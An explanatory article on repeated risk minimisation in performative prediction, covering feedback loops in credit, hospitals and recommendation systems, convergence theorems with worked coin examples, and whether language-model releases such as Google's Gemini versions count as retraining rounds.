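# Repeated risk minimisation: training to convergence before a few deployments, and why its side effects are hard to mitigate

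## What does it mean to retrain a model on data it has changed?

Repeated risk minimisation (RRM) is a procedure for keeping a predictive model up to date when people react to its predictions. An organisation trains a model fully on the data it has, puts it into use (deploys it), collects the data that follow, and trains again. The deployed model's predictions partly shape the new data, because borrowers, drivers and video viewers act differently in response to them. The next model is then trained on this changed behaviour.

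Researchers call such predictions *performative*. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologise", which perform an act when spoken. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the present mathematical framework and the name RRM. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the same main title, traces the underlying problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong.

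Many of the remedies that researchers have since proposed need numerous deployments. In *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) object that organisations often deploy a model only once, after full training. They argue that repeated risk minimisation with few deployments is therefore the default in many applications, and that existing mitigation methods largely do not address it.

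### The lender's loop

The standard example is credit. A bank's model estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The higher repayments are harder to meet, and some borrowers default who would have repaid a loan at a lower rate. When the bank retrains the model, it treats those defaults as ordinary facts about borrowers of that type. Unless the bank also takes the interest rate into account, the new model predicts a higher risk for the next such applicant, the bank charges more, and the cycle repeats.

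*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) uses a large randomised trial to estimate how much price affects default. The trial assigned 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 per cent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base rate of 19 per cent. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points, and the trial found no effect among the newest borrowers. Over eighteen months, losing a formal job had about seven times the effect of the rate change. If the effect of price is proportional, a ten-point surcharge would add less than one point to default. The loop therefore exists, but in this population pricing would account for a modest part of the defaults that a model later learns from.

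The trial covered people who already held the card, so it could not detect a second channel, the effect of rates on who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lender with only this channel. Low-risk borrowers are more sensitive to cost, so high rates drive them away and leave a pool that is riskier on average, although the chance of default at any given risk score stays the same.

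Applicants may also change their payment patterns or other financial features to get a better score, which breaks the correlations the model learned from older records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) treats this as harder to fix than the interest-rate effect, since a lender could in principle handle that effect by predicting default conditional on the rate.

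A feedback loop can reinforce a prediction or undermine it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts online recommendations, where users click on whatever the model ranks highly, with traffic forecasts, where drivers jam the recommended route.

### The distribution map and what follows from it

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z be one data record, such as a borrower's features and the outcome of the loan. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that all records come from one fixed distribution.

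The framework of Perdomo and colleagues replaces that fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The change that a deployment causes in the data is its *performative effect*. The *original distribution*, D(0), describes the data without any influence from a deployed model. The map can represent changes in features, outcomes or both, so it covers all three of the lender's channels. It is defined for every possible model, but the lender observes it only for the models it has deployed.

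The map D(θ) simplifies in two ways. The same model produces the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it, whatever came before, and D(θ) describes the data once reactions have settled. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, whereas loan applicants may need years to adapt. Some extensions of the framework let the data depend on their own past as well as on the model.

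The usual measure of how strongly people react is the *sensitivity*, ε. It bounds how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, the model does not affect the data, and the problem is ordinary risk minimisation.

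Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on records from distribution D. The *performative risk* is then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The parameter θ appears twice in the formula, once as the predictor and once as a cause of the data. The bank incurs this loss after deployment, and it can differ considerably from the loss the bank measured in training.

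The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk:

θₒ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

"Arg min" means the value at which the expression is smallest. Finding it would require judging each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

A *stable point* satisfies a different condition:

θₛ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

Now the distribution stays fixed while the candidate models vary. If the bank deploys θₛ, collects the resulting data and retrains, it gets θₛ back. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is comparatively easy to check, because it requires data from deploying only one model. Certifying an optimum requires comparing it with all other models on data that nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict the model, even though another model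 might do better. In general, neither property implies the other. The optimum's performative risk never exceeds that of a stable point, and the two conditions coincide when there is no performative effect.

RRM, finally, is the update rule

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Each new model has the minimum loss on the data produced under the previous one. One *round* consists of collecting data, training fully and deploying. Comparing the last two formulas shows that a stable point is exactly a model that RRM leaves unchanged. Hardt treats "retraining" and RRM as the same thing. The formula assumes exact knowledge of D(θₜ), but a real organisation has only a finite sample. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore describe RRM as an idealised algorithm. Cyffers and colleagues keep the name for a version that uses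 a fixed number of fresh records per round and adds *regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters or predictions, to the training loss.

### Learning and steering

Suppose that model φ is currently in use and the bank is considering a replacement θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the replacement into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the loss of the new model on current data. The term in brackets is the change in that loss once the new model has moved the data. The equation is a tautology, as they say, but it shows two ways to achieve a low loss. An organisation can fit current conditions better, or it can move the data to a distribution on which its model has a lower loss. They call the first *learning* and the second *steering*. For example, a video platform learns when it discovers what its viewers like, and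 steers when it pushes them towards tastes that suit its objectives.

RRM minimises only the first term. The second term plays no part in the choice of θ, but it does not vanish, because deploying a new model changes the data whatever the model was trained to do. The performative effect can therefore be large under RRM without any steering, in the sense of training that lowers the loss by influencing people.

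Other methods bring the second term into the calculation. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) does this through the gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss increases fastest. The gradient of the performative risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the ordinary training gradient, which the bank can estimate by averaging over the records it holds. The second describes how the loss changes because the distribution moves with θ, and no single dataset contains that information. The algorithm estimates the second part by comparing data from several past deployments, takes a step using the full gradient, deploys the result and estimates again. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) instead proposes building an explicit model of the distribution map and then optimising against that model.

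Cyffers and colleagues describe many of these approaches as alternating between minimising the loss and steering the distribution, which requires repeated deployments. RRM runs one complete minimisation per deployment. Frequent deployment alone does not make a method account for the shift, because an organisation can deploy after every ordinary gradient step and still ignore the second term.

### Two meanings of convergence

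The literature uses "convergence" in two senses that are easy to confuse. When Cyffers and colleagues write that under RRM "one trains until convergence before deployment", they mean that in a single training run, the optimiser works on one fixed dataset until the loss reaches its minimum. When Miller and colleagues criticise a learner who would "myopically retrain until convergence", they mean retraining until the sequence of deployed models θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on reaches a stable point, where a further round returns the same model.

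A bank's training run uses computing time and may converge overnight. The sequence of deployed models takes much longer to converge, because the bank has to deploy repeatedly and wait each time until borrowers have reacted and loans have run their course.

A model can fit its data as well as any model could and still be far from stable. Suppose that each round closes one tenth of the remaining distance to the stable point. After three rounds, with every training run carried to its minimum, 73 per cent of the original distance remains. If each round closes nine tenths, 0.1 per cent remains. Cyffers and colleagues hold that a few iterations suffice in practice, and theorems guarantee rapid convergence to the stable point when people react weakly enough to the model. But an organisation that deploys once or twice, even if it trains each model to convergence, often has too few rounds to get close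 to the stable point. Its users are affected by the models it deploys along the way, so the performative risk of those models matters at least as much as that of the stable point.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an example small enough to work by hand. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and an outcome Y is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y will be 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability, once the model is in use, is

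½ + μX + εθX

μ is the association between feature and outcome without any model. ε is the strength of the reaction and, here, also the sensitivity of the distribution map. The loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction. This example uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Under the original distribution, Y is 1 in 70 per cent of cases with X = +1 and in 30 per cent of cases with X = −1. The two cases are symmetric, so we only need to follow X = +1.

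On fixed data, the prediction with the lowest squared loss is the true rate, so RRM sets θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.25θₜ. At θ = 0 the true rate is 0.7, and the first training run returns θ = 0.2. Deploying this model raises the true rate to 0.75, but the model still predicts 0.7. The second run returns θ = 0.25 and the third returns 0.2625. The sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267, and each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance.

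For the performative risk, an appendix to *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives a convenient form: the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the true rate and the prediction. The variance is the part of the loss that no prediction could remove once the data are given. With the numbers above, the sum simplifies to

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ²

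This is lowest at θ = 0.4, in agreement with the general formula μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Model | θ | Prediction at X = +1 | True rate after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| RRM, round 1 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| RRM, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.181 |
| RRM, round 3 | 0.2625 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.179 |
| Stable point | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
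| Performative optimum | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

At the stable point, the prediction matches the true rate of about 77 per cent. At the optimum, the model predicts 0.9 when the true rate is 0.8, and this miscalibration adds 0.01 to the loss. But the exaggerated prediction also pushes the true rate further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The variance falls from 0.179 to 0.160, a reduction larger than the added error.

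The split into learning and steering shows why RRM never gets there. Suppose the stable model is in use and someone proposes θ = 0.4. On current data the proposal has a loss of 0.197, clearly worse than the stable model's 0.179, so an organisation that looks only at current data will reject it. But the steering term, which appears only after deployment, is −0.027 and brings the total loss down to 0.170.

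In the example, RRM does not lose much by this. The first round alone achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in loss, and the loss at the stable point is about 5 per cent above the optimum. The size of the gap depends on the problem, and Miller and colleagues construct cases in which it is arbitrarily large.

The sign of the reaction also matters. In the first round above, the training loss is 0.21 and the performative risk is 0.19, so the reaction helps. If people instead react against the prediction, with ε = −0.25, the first training run returns the same model with the same training loss, but the loss after deployment is 0.23. In later rounds the parameter moves to 0.15 and then 0.1625, landing on alternate sides of the stable point at 0.16 as it converges. The optimal parameter is 0.133, where the model predicts 0.633 and the true rate is 0.667. When people react against the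 prediction, the lowest loss comes from understating the association, because a more extreme prediction would push outcomes closer to an even chance.

"Optimal" refers only to the loss. If Y = 1 meant default in the original, self-fulfilling version of the coin, 70 per cent of the high-risk group would default without a model, 77 per cent under the stable model and 80 per cent under the optimal one. The low-risk group's default rate would fall from 30 per cent to 23 and 20 per cent respectively. The bank's forecasts would improve because the model had widened the gap between the two groups' default rates.

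Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a low loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that, for some distribution maps, a predictor can be almost perfectly calibrated on the data it induces and still have nearly the highest performative risk of any predictor. In the case constructed for the proof, the risk is highest at a prediction of one half, and lowering it requires predictions that change the outcomes.

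## Is training to convergence before a few deployments the normal practice?

Cyffers and colleagues claim that RRM with few rounds is the default in many applications. Their basis is the remark that "in practice, deployment often happens only once after full training", and they add that deployments are few because they are costly. They assert this without measuring it, to motivate a mathematical study of regularisation.

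An organisation that deploys only once does not repeat risk minimisation. People would react to the model, but no later model would be trained on their reaction. The claim makes more sense for organisations that leave each model in place for a long time and deploy only a few replacements over the life of the product.

The question also combines training to convergence with infrequent deployment, though either can occur without the other. A company could train every model to its minimum loss and still replace it each night, or it could adjust its model slightly once a year without ever training it fully. Evidence about how often organisations deploy therefore doesn't show whether they train to convergence.

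### What other researchers assume

In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) distinguish updating a model's parameters from deploying the updated model. Ordinary machine learning has no reason to separate the two, but in performative prediction only deployment changes the data distribution. A company can therefore choose how many updates to make for each deployment.

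They study two ways of choosing when to deploy. Under *greedy deploy*, the company observes one record, takes one gradient step and puts the new model into use at once. Under *lazy deploy*, it takes many steps on many records before deploying. In their running example, a service predicts how long a trip will take, and greedy deploy means updating the service after every trip. They motivate lazy deploy by observing that in many realistic settings data are plentiful, while deployment in a large production environment is expensive. RRM goes further than lazy deploy because it trains all the way to the minimum before each deployment.

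This supports Cyffers and colleagues on cost, though it too is an assumption about practice, not a finding. Hardt supports them on how common retraining is. He describes it as the way to cope with performativity "in all applications", and says organisations repeat it indefinitely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also call repeated retraining the tried and true heuristic for every kind of distribution shift. If they are right, RRM is used everywhere, but "indefinitely" is hard to reconcile with "few". A bank that retrains once a year for twenty years fits Hardt's description, but whether it also fits that of Cyffers and colleagues depends on whether one looks at the first three years or all twenty.

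Organisations can also run RRM without intending to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, distinguishes changes in the data that a model causes from those with outside causes. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital uses, but a triage model may also change which patients arrive, and when. A hospital that retrains to keep up with ageing will also train on the effects of its triage model, because both changes are in the same records.

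### Lending

A lender cannot learn from a loan until the borrower has had time to default. Suppose a bank counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within twelve months. It needs three months of applications to collect enough records, and another three months to fit, check and approve a new model. One round then takes eighteen months, and three rounds take four and a half years. The bank could speed up the computing and the checking, but it would still have to wait twelve months to see which borrowers default.

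Retraining more often helps less than one might expect. If the bank refits its model every month, each refit relies on loans that are at least a year old, and an earlier model set their terms. The effects of a model deployed in January first appear in complete outcome data the following January. By then the bank has made twelve deployments, but its training data have captured only one round of borrowers' reactions. The bank could use an earlier signal, such as a missed first payment, but it would then be predicting something other than default.

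Validation adds to the delay. US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk called for people other than a model's developers to validate it. A replacement may also require changes to pricing rules, to the reasons the bank gives rejected applicants, and to the systems that read the score. The bank has to do this work for each deployment, regardless of how much the new model differs from the old one.

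Fybish and Susnjak also point out that when a bank uses a model to approve loans, its later records may include only the approved applicants. The bank then sees how its interest rates affected those borrowers, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. More rounds do not supply these missing outcomes unless the bank approves some of the rejected applicants anyway.

Lending is therefore a good example to support the claim that rounds are few. However, the argument is based on how long loans take to default, not on data on what banks do. It is also better evidence about the number of rounds than about the number of deployments, which can be much larger.

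### Medicine

Outcomes can arrive much sooner in a hospital. Fybish and Susnjak use two clinical models as running examples. The first estimates whether a patient will return to hospital shortly after discharge. A high score can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return, which makes the prediction wrong. The second estimates the risk of death. A high score can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient may die as a result.

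In the readmission case, a hospital could have fresh outcomes within weeks. But if it retrained on them without recording who received follow-up care, the new model would learn that patients who used to score high now rarely return. It would give them lower scores, and they might lose the care that had kept them out of hospital. The mortality model would have the opposite error, because deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment would seem to confirm the original scores. A hospital that understands either problem has a reason besides expense to retrain cautiously.

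Regulation also discourages frequent deployment in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software as a medical device, and a manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. These modifications can include retraining. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. This moves part of the approval work to the beginning, although the manufacturer still has to carry out the tests. Some hospital risk scores fall outside these rules, so regulation cannot fully explain why deployment in medicine is infrequent.

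### Recommendation and advertising

The claim is weakest for services that rank videos, posts and advertisements. Hardt gives the example of a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays the videos with the longest predicted times more prominently. The outcome is available as soon as the visitor stops watching, and a large platform collects enormous numbers of them every day. The platform does not normally need a regulator's permission to change its ranking model, and it can automate deployment.

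Large services of this kind commonly refresh their ranking models daily, and some feed new clicks into them continuously. They often start from the existing parameters and adjust them to recent data instead of retraining from scratch. This practice is closer to greedy or lazy deploy than to RRM with a few rounds. It does not fit the claim, since there are many deployments and training need not reach a minimum before each one. Engineers still rebuild these models from time to time, for instance to change the architecture, and they usually test a rebuilt model on part of the traffic before releasing it to everyone.

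The number of updates can still overstate the number of rounds. Moving a video to the top of the page changes clicks within minutes, but viewers' tastes may take months to change, and video makers may take even longer to change what they produce. For a platform that updates every day, each update is therefore close to a full round for the effect of page position, but many updates pass before the slower changes appear in its data.

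How much this exception matters depends on whether one counts organisations, predictions or the people whom the predictions reach. Cyffers and colleagues refer to "many applications", and their claim could hold for a large majority of organisations that use predictive models, since most do not run a global video platform. Ranking systems account for a much larger share of predictions and people reached, so "default" is a poor description by those measures.

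Some products built on language models are also retrained and redeployed often. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a code editor, described how they trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, and released new versions several times a day, so each version learned from reactions to a very recent predecessor. Programmers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, so Cursor avoids the long wait for outcomes that slows a lender. However, an acceptance doesn't show whether the suggestion made the code better a month later.

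### When does a release count as a round?

Language-model release dates are easier to find than training schedules because developers announce them, but they are a poor substitute for a count of rounds. A release is part of the loop only if people use the model enough to change their behaviour and the developer trains a later model on data that contain the change.

Suppose the bank in the coin example releases four models in a year and trains each on the original records. Every training run returns θ = 0.2, whereas under RRM the second would return 0.25. The bank may have improved its software between releases, and each release affects borrowers, but the fourth model reflects borrowers' reactions no more than the first does.

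In one intermediate case, the second training set contains equal numbers of original records and records produced under the first model. The average association in the data is then halfway between 0.2 and 0.25, so training returns 0.225. The bank has trained fully and deployed again, but the model has moved half as far as it would in an RRM round, because half of the training data predate the first model.

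Hardt uses a mixture of the same kind to describe language models. Let P* be the distribution of words in a stable source of high-quality text, and let Pₜ be the distribution that the current model produces. The next training set then has the distribution

Qₜ = (1 − λₜ)P* + λₜPₜ

where λₜ is the share of text that the current model generated. If λₜ is zero, the next model learns nothing from the current one's output, however many people used it. If λₜ is one, the model trains entirely on its own output. Hardt also considers developers who keep old data and add to them, and he notes that practical pipelines rarely discard data. A model that is in use for only a few weeks may then contribute very little to the next training set.

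The formula leaves out several ways a real model can affect later training. Users may rate its answers, change the questions they ask, or publish text they would not otherwise have written. The public web also contains text from other companies' models, so a company can train on the effects of a competitor's release even if its own most recent release has not affected its data.

### Google's releases in 2025 and 2026

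If each release counted as a round, Google's recent record would be strong evidence against the claim that rounds are few. Google's release log for developers shows that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on 19 May 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. The gaps shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20. Gemini 4 Argon followed on 13 October.

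The dates of the training data suggest a different answer. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its developer does not expect it to know about events. In 2025 Google reported the same cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the autumn version in *Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview*, and the first Gemini 3 model in *Gemini models*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a newer cutoff for a later model, with an exception.

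| Model | Release or latest update | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | September 2025 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |

If the cutoffs accurately reflect the training text, the November 2025 model had learned little or nothing from what people wrote in response to the June and September versions. In terms of public text, the three belong to the same round. Their training text could still contain performative effects from chatbots that people used before January 2025.

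Gemini 3.7 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, four months after Gemini 3 Pro Preview launched in November 2025, so its training text could reflect some reactions to that model. It could hardly reflect public reactions to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which became available after the cutoff. Google released all three Flash models between May and August.

Google's descriptions of how its models relate to one another support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model it is based on, and Google DeepMind in turn bases 3.7 on 3.6. The company refers readers to the 3.6 documentation for details of 3.7's training data, and presents the new model as the result of algorithmic improvements. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes a similar relationship between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Building on an existing model can save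 a developer much of the cost of training from scratch, and lets it release improvements without first collecting a new body of text.

However, a developer can add recent conversations, user ratings or specially written exercises late in training without necessarily updating the model's knowledge of world events, so the knowledge cutoff may not reflect these additions. Google's documents do not rule this out. The cutoffs are therefore good evidence about training data from public text, but weak evidence about data from users' interactions with the product.

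The date of a release also differs from the date users move to the new model. Google launched Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 17 December 2025 but, according to its log, switched the default name "gemini-flash-latest" to that model only on 21 January 2026, five weeks later. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, the company began redirecting requests for it to 3.8. It was still serving the much older Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. Data from such a period reflect several models at once, whereas the simple form of RRM assumes that each dataset comes from a single deployed model.

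The pace increased again in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), dated 18 November, counts Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The releases were therefore at most about sixteen days apart on average. For each one to complete a round, Google would have had to release a model, wait for people to react, gather the results, train the next model on them and test it in that time. The Cursor example suggests that a company can do this for a late stage of training on user feedback. It is hard to see how a company could do it when training a large model from scratch.

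The differences between Neon and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, do not suggest a refit to newer data either. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence. Its price per token (a piece of a word) is a quarter below Carbon's standard price, and it produces about 110 tokens per second, compared with Carbon's 57. Google may have been offering customers a cheaper and faster alternative, which it could do with much the same training data.

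So a developer can release models faster and still go through few rounds, at least if it trains mainly on text it gathered earlier. Each new model can change how people write, search or program as soon as they start using it, but those changes may not reach a training set until several releases later.

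## When does repeated retraining settle, and where?

An organisation that can retrain only a few times needs to know how much each round achieves. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which every round of RRM brings the model closer to a single stable point, and it limits the fraction of the distance that can remain after each round.

### How much one round achieves

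The theorem uses the sensitivity ε and two properties of the loss function. The first, *joint smoothness*, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. For a constant β,

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β · ‖z − z′‖

and the same limit applies when the parameters change and the record stays fixed. The second, *strong convexity*, requires the loss to curve upwards at least as much as a parabola. For a constant γ greater than zero,

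ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (γ/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The loss forms a narrow bowl with a clear lowest point when γ is large, but the bowl is nearly flat when γ is close to zero, so a slight tilt can move its lowest point a long way.

Let G(θ) be the model that RRM returns after the organisation has deployed θ. Then, for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

To see why, suppose two banks have deployed models one unit apart. By the definition of sensitivity, their data differ by at most ε. When both banks retrain, the first bank's loss has zero slope at its new minimum. The second bank's loss has a slope of at most εβ there, because the slope changes by at most β per unit of difference in the data. The second bank's slope changes by at least γ per unit moved towards its own minimum, so the two minima are at most εβ/γ apart.

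Suppose the first bank deployed a stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. Each time the second bank retrains, the distance between its model and the stable one is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, there is exactly one stable model, and RRM converges to it from any starting model. In the coin example, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.25, so the factor is 0.25.

After t rounds, at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ of the original distance remains.

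| Factor εβ/γ | Left after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Rounds for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% | 2% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 459 |

For the lender whose rounds last eighteen months, seven rounds take ten and a half years and 44 take 66 years. Someone who will deploy two or three times can therefore rely on the theorem only if the factor is well below a half. Whether the factor is just below or just above one hardly matters to them, because after three rounds a factor of 0.95 leaves 86 per cent of the distance and a factor of 1.05 can increase it to 116 per cent. The difference becomes large only over dozens of rounds.

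These figures are upper limits, and RRM may converge faster on a particular problem. However, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the existing bounds are tight for methods that train only on the latest data, so the general guarantee for those methods can't be improved much. Methods that also reuse earlier datasets can beat these bounds.

Measuring distance to the stable point can also make an unfinished sequence look worse than it is. Farina and Perdomo instead call a model approximately stable if, on the data it induces, no other model would have a much lower loss. In the coin example, retraining the starting model lowers the loss on its current data by 0.04. One round later, retraining lowers the loss by 0.0025, a sixteenth as much, because the reduction depends on the square of the distance between the old and new models. A bank can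 measure this reduction after any deployment without knowing where the stable point is.

With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires the factor to be below one half. It shows only that the models enter a small region around the stable point and, with high probability, stay there. The number of records required grows very quickly as the region shrinks. For records with ten features and an outcome, halving the region's radius multiplies the number by about 2,000.

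### Ways in which retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs all its conditions, by constructing a counterexample for each one. Their simplest example violates the limit on sensitivity. A model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 otherwise.

A hypothetical school tutors all its pupils when their predicted chance of failing is at least one half. Tutoring always works, and without it everyone fails. If the school deploys a prediction of 0, nobody gets tutoring and everyone fails, so retraining returns 1. The school then tutors everyone, nobody fails, and retraining returns 0. No stable point exists, and RRM alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Every training run ends with a loss of zero, but every deployment incurs a loss of 1, the highest possible, so changing the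 number of rounds would not help. The performative optimum is a prediction of ½, with a loss of 0.25.

Farina and Perdomo consider this kind of failure realistic. They call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often intervene when a score crosses a threshold, which makes the outcome jump. But if people's scores are widely spread, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the threshold, and the overall distribution may still change gradually. The distribution changes abruptly when many people have the same score, as in the example.

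The second failure occurs no matter how weak the performative effect is. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. After the organisation deploys θ = 1, the outcome is slightly positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1, but deploying −1 makes the outcome slightly negative and moves the minimum back to 1. The only stable point is 0, and RRM never reaches it unless it starts there. Because the loss has no curvature in θ, even a tiny slope puts the minimum at the edge of the permitted range.

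This oscillation does the organisation little harm if the effect is weak, because the performative risk is βε at 1 and −1, compared with zero at the optimum. The people who receive the predictions may still object to a model that reverses every round. A quadratic penalty on the parameters would add the missing curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty makes RRM converge when ε is below one.

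In the third case the loss is well behaved but the reaction is too strong. The loss is again the squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ, so each round replaces the model θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 1.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, away from the stable point at −2. The performative risk rises from 1 to 2.25, 5.1 and 11.4, so three rounds are enough to do considerable damage. Each retraining run would nevertheless appear to have fitted its data perfectly.

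Even when reactions are strong, a stable point exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters must stay within fixed limits. Finding that point may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that this is PPAD-hard when the factor is well above one, so it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. This hardness result concerns worst cases, and Hardt shows that suitably normalised or regularised retraining can converge under strong influence if outcomes contain a signal that does not depend on the model.

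Another way around the problem is to use several models instead of one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, treats retraining as "follow the leader", the classical method of picking the model with the lowest total loss on all the data so far. The school would then predict the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, its predictions would be 1, ½, ⅓, ½, 0.4, ½ and so on, approaching one half. If the school picks at random among these models, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single replacement would do much better on the data the mixture produces. The result holds for any distribution map, but it concerns long sequences of models, and after one round the school's prediction is still 1.

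### How far the stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable point and the performative optimum:

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

Here L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in a record. The bound applies to every stable point and every optimum, whether or not RRM converges.

The proof compares the two terms of the split into learning and steering. Suppose the organisation replaces the stable model with the optimum, a distance r away. The loss on the current data rises by at least (γ/2)r², because the stable model minimises that loss, which has curvature of at least γ. The replacement also shifts the data by at most εr, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεr. The optimum cannot have a higher performative risk than the stable model, so this reduction must be at least as large as the rise on the current data, which requires r ≤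 2L_zε/γ.

The bound is small when the effect is weak and the curvature strong, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. In the coin example, γ is 2 and L_z is 1, provided that all predictions are valid probabilities. With ε = 0.25 the bound is 0.25, and the true distance is 0.13. The stable point is at 0.267, so the bound allows the optimum to lie anywhere from 0.017 to the largest permitted value, 0.5. At the lower end the feature would barely affect the predictions, and at the upper end it would be decisive. A related bound on the difference in performative risk is about 0.56, while the actual difference is 0.009. That bound is of no use to the bank, because predicting one half every time gives a loss of only 0.25.

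The distance can also matter a great deal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can curve downwards, like an upturned bowl, even when the convergence theorem applies. A variant of the coin shows what can then happen. Let μ be 0, so that without a model the feature has no association with the outcome, and let ε be 0.6. The factor is 0.6, so RRM converges, and the stable point is θ = 0. The performative risk is

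PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ²

which is highest at the stable point. If an organisation starts at θ = 0.5, RRM moves it to 0.3 and then 0.18, and the performative risk rises from 0.20 to 0.232 and 0.244. Each new model has a lower loss than its predecessor on the data it was trained on. Deployment then weakens the association that made the outcome predictable, and the loss ends up higher than before. RRM converges, as the theorem says it must, to the worst model available. The bound on the distance is 0.6, wider than the gap between the stable point and any permitted model, so it gives no warning.

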